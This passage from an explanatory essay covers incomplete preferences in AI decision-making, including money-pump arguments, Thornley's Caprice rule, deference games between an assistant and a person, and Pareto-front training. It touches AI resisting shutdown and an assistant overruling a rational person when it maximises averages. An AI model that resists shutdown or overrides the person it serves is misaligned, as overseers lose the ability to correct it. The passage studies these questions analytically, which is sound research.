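| Keep the status quo unless something beats it | A chatbot that now gives A switches to A+, and one that gives B stays with B | The result depends on the starting point |
| Ask a person | The reader says whether he wants the full answer or the short one | It takes his time, and he may not know either |
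| Gather more comparisons | A+ or B, if raters turn out to have a preference | If they have none, the gap remains |
| Randomise | A+ or B, by coin toss | Nobody can give a reason for the result |
| Apply a stated policy, such as "if the reader may be in danger, send the answer that is easiest to read" | B | Someone has to write the policy and defend it |

Asking the reader can work even when raters have no preference, because the reader may know he wants something he can read in ten seconds.

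Randomising raises another problem. A coin toss between A+ and B averages 6 on both qualities, compared with M's 5, so the multi-utility theorem implies that the rater prefers the toss to M, although she prefers neither A+ nor B to M. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses a similar case, in which a consumer with holdings worth (0, 0) is offered a lottery between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). It proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which someone who prefers none of a lottery's outcomes to what she has doesn't prefer the lottery either. Given some natural constraints on incomplete preferences, the axiom conflicts with independence, so the paper develops a theory with a weaker form of independence. A rater who accepts Negative Dominance can therefore choose M even when the coin toss is available, which full independence rules out.

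A stated policy works best after the system has removed the beaten options. Benavoli and colleagues note that such two-stage procedures, with a secondary criterion for the final choice, explain many patterns in how people choose. Applying the policy to pairs instead can make a system cycle through the same options. Suppose the policy for unranked pairs is to send the answer that takes less computing time. A takes 2 seconds, B takes 3, and A+ takes 4 because it needs an extra editing pass. The policy then favours A over B and B over A+, while the rater prefers A+ to A. If the system compares all three together, it removes A first and sends B. If it compares them two at a time, it may replace A+ with B and then B with A.

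### The money-pump argument

A well-known argument for completeness relies on those two replacements. Suppose a developer reviews a chatbot's standard headache answer at each update and accepts any replacement that raters don't rank below the current answer. The chatbot starts with A+. Raters can't rank B against A+, so the first update replaces A+ with B. They can't rank A against B either, so the next update replaces B with A. Readers now get A, which every rater ranks below A+.

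In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a money-pump argument as one in which an otherwise rational agent that violates some requirement ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. The two swaps fit this definition if A is A+ with a small fee attached. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

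The preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson distinguishes a missing preference from an indeterminate one. The distinction affects the headache example. If the rater's preferences are merely indeterminate, any precise version of them that permits swapping A+ for B also ranks B above A, and so forbids then swapping B for A.

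An agent can avoid this loss by keeping what it has unless it prefers an alternative, but then it can miss improvements. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, and their average utilities are 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5, because they still eat anchovy half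 the time but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half.

If one kind of offer is more common than the other, Wentworth and Lorell have the two people lift their vetoes at random, with probabilities that keep the overall chance of anchovy the same. They conclude that a system with this kind of gap in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones. Their argument requires the same pattern as the headache example, where one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. They call it an intuitive sketch, and one of its assumptions is that both people expect the same offers.

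### Remembering what was turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the discussion below the essay that the decision rules cause the losses, not the gaps. He proposed a different rule, Caprice. An agent that follows it never makes a series of trades if another available series would end with something at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. It chooses freely among the rest.

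In the headache example, an agent that starts with A+ can end with A+, B or A. The rule excludes A, because keeping A+ was possible and better. So an agent that has swapped A+ for B refuses to swap B for A. The rule also works for future improvements. If John and David know that they can later swap anchovy for pepperoni, they accept the anchovy, and they don't end up with mushroom whether or not they make the later swap. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) also formally defends the view that incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation.

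One commenter objected that the rule completes the agent's preferences one decision at a time. After swapping A+ for B, the agent refuses A, just as if it preferred B to A. Thornley agreed that the preferences would become complete in practice once the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. In the headache example, the swap closes the gap between B and A but not the one between B and A+, since the agent can still swap back. Thornley also acknowledged that such an agent would be indifferent to completing its preferences in advance. This is a problem for his own proposal, which relies on lasting gaps to make AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

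Even when the agent acts as if it ranks every option, its behaviour isn't evidence of what raters prefer. An agent that gave up A+ for B refuses A because of that earlier choice. Another agent with the same preferences might take A if offered only A and B. An observer who inferred a ranking from either agent's choices would mistake the effect of its history for a preference.

Wentworth objected that Caprice requires the agent to know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can treat a trade as a lottery over what it may lead to. Suppose an agent holds A, and swapping it for B would give it a 50 per cent chance of later being offered A+, which it would accept. On average, the swap scores 6 on each quality, while A scores 8 and 3. Neither is better on both qualities, so the agent may swap or keep A. If it keeps A, it may miss A+, but it hasn't chosen anything it knew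 to be worse than an alternative.

Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but argued that the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Let B+ be an improved version of B. Suppose that half the time an agent that chooses A loses the chance of A+, and half the time an agent that chooses B loses the chance of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the chance that it misses an improvement is

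$$0.5p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so committing it to one option gains nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60 per cent, committing the agent to B reduces the chance of a miss to 40 per cent. To do better than that, the agent needs foresight.

An older proposal is resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, sees this as cooperation between a person's successive selves and offers ways to carry it out that prevent money pumps and are computationally manageable. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as an answer to the argument.

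Another commenter on the essay pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes reversible trades and repeated opportunities to trade. Someone who asks about a headache once and reads one answer doesn't face a series of trades. The argument applies better to systems that act over long periods and to developers who keep updating a model. A simple protection for those developers is to compare each new version with all earlier versions as well as the current one.

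### Deferring to a person

A system that can't rank two options can let a person decide. Benavoli and colleagues use a game to study whether an assistant designed to serve that person's utility would benefit from deferring to her. The assistant has found a new act that might improve on the current one. It can carry out the new act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts or rejects the act. The assistant's payoff is the person's utility. Proposition 1 covers four cases, which differ in whether the person makes random errors when comparing the acts and whether the assistant is certain of her utility.

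| | Person makes no errors | Person makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is certain of her utility | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| Assistant is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

Suppose the assistant is certain that the new act is worth 1 and the current one is worth 0. If the person's judgement of each act has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, she accepts the new act with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76 per cent. Deferring to her is then worth 0.76, compared with 1 for acting without her. Now suppose the assistant thinks the new act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. Acting without her is worth 0.5 on average. Deferring is worth 1 if she makes no errors, because she accepts the act only when it is good. If she makes the same random errors as before, deferring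 is still worth 0.80.

A standard reward model has no measure of uncertainty, so an assistant that relies on it treats its scores as certain, even when they are based on few comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. An assistant that used only a best estimate of the utility never deferred, but assistants that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

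Forced choices make the problem worse because they can make a rational person look error-prone, as Lemma 4 of the same paper shows. An assistant that is certain will then see no benefit in deferring to her, although she has made no mistake. In Proposition 5, the person can treat options as incomparable. Each act has several utilities, and she accepts the new act only if it beats the current one. If she makes no errors, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning neither alternative beats it, whether or not the assistant is certain. If she does make errors and the assistant is certain, deferring still loses.

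"Never dominated" is a weaker guarantee than "optimal" because it permits deference without requiring it. Benavoli and colleagues also say their results hold where one act beats the other, and that otherwise the assistant remains undecided. This restriction excludes the hardest cases. Suppose the current act is worth (0, 0), and the assistant thinks the new one is equally likely to be worth (4, −2) or (−2, 4). The person would reject the new act in either case, so deferring is worth (0, 0). Acting without her is worth (1, 1) on average, which is better on both utilities.

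The problem also arises with less extreme numbers. If the new act's two utilities are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting averages 1 on each utility and deferring averages only 0.91. An assistant that maximises averages would overrule a rational person in both examples. An assistant that accepts Negative Dominance would not have to overrule her in the first example, because she prefers neither possible outcome to what she has.

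The game also assumes that the assistant's only aim is the person's utility and that asking her has no downside. If asking has any downside, an assistant that is certain of her utility never defers to her, even if she makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge work by Garber and others showing that the guarantees can fail if the assistant and the person hold different beliefs about the world.

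### Whether training needs a complete ranking

In reinforcement learning, a policy specifies how to act in every situation, and training usually aims for an optimal one. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) examines when an optimal policy exists if the goal is a preference relation instead of a reward. It defines a policy as optimal if, from every situation that can arise, its results are at least as good as those of any other policy.

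An optimal policy provably exists, even without a reward function, if preferences over lotteries of possible histories form a complete ranking and mixing the same third lottery into two others never reverses their order. For example, suppose a developer ranks policies by average safety and uses average helpfulness only to break exact ties. This goal has an optimal policy, although no single reward can express it because any weight on helpfulness, however small, would let a large enough gain in helpfulness outweigh a tiny loss of safety.

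The theorem therefore requires completeness but not a reward. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, and Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a complete ranking that has none. In their example, the agent does best, judged from the start, if it never takes a certain action, but after one particular opening it does best to take that action, so no policy is best from both points.

If some pairs of policies are unranked, there may be no policy that is at least as good as all the others. But among any finite number of policies, at least one is unbeaten. We can find one by starting with any policy and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. Transitivity rules out returning to an earlier policy, so the search must stop.

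Drago and colleagues take this approach. They say that with several objectives there is typically no single best behaviour, so the goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of behaviours that no other behaviour beats. After learning a separate reward for each objective, a developer can use standard multi-objective methods to find these behaviours. The simplest method is to train one model for each of several weights. With a weight of 0.7 on thoroughness, the best headache answer is A+, and with a weight of 0.3 it is B. This method never finds M, because no weight puts M first. The front is also only as reliable as the learned rewards, which the recorded answers may not fully determine.

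### Visible gaps and hidden choices

When some options are left unranked, the number left to choose among grows with the number of qualities that matter. If 100 answers have independent scores on each quality, the average number that no other answer beats on every quality is about 5 with two qualities, 14 with three and 28 with four. Someone asking about a headache is unlikely to want 28 answers to choose from. A developer can shorten the list by finding out roughly how raters trade one quality against another, because even a range of weights is enough to rank many pairs.

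Asking the reader takes time, and some readers need an answer immediately. If a faulty boiler may be filling the room with carbon monoxide, a chatbot makes a serious mistake by asking how long its answer should be. A system that leaves some options unranked therefore needs a default for urgent cases, and someone has to decide what it is.

A system with a single score also chooses between A+ and B, but perhaps nobody decided which it should choose. The order can depend on how raters handled a forced question or on which pairs the developer asked about. A chatbot may then apply that order to millions of users. A doctor who reads a policy of sending the easiest answer in an emergency can object that it leaves out a warning sign, but a score of 0.58 gives her nothing comparable to object to.

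A developer who adopts such a policy can still store it as a single score, for example by setting the weight on thoroughness to 0.4 and recording why. The ranking is then complete, and the record shows which part came from raters and which from the developer. This extra work is hard to justify for poems about goldfish, since a reader who dislikes one can ask for another, but easier to justify for medical advice, where a reader who gets a wrong answer may not be able to ask again.
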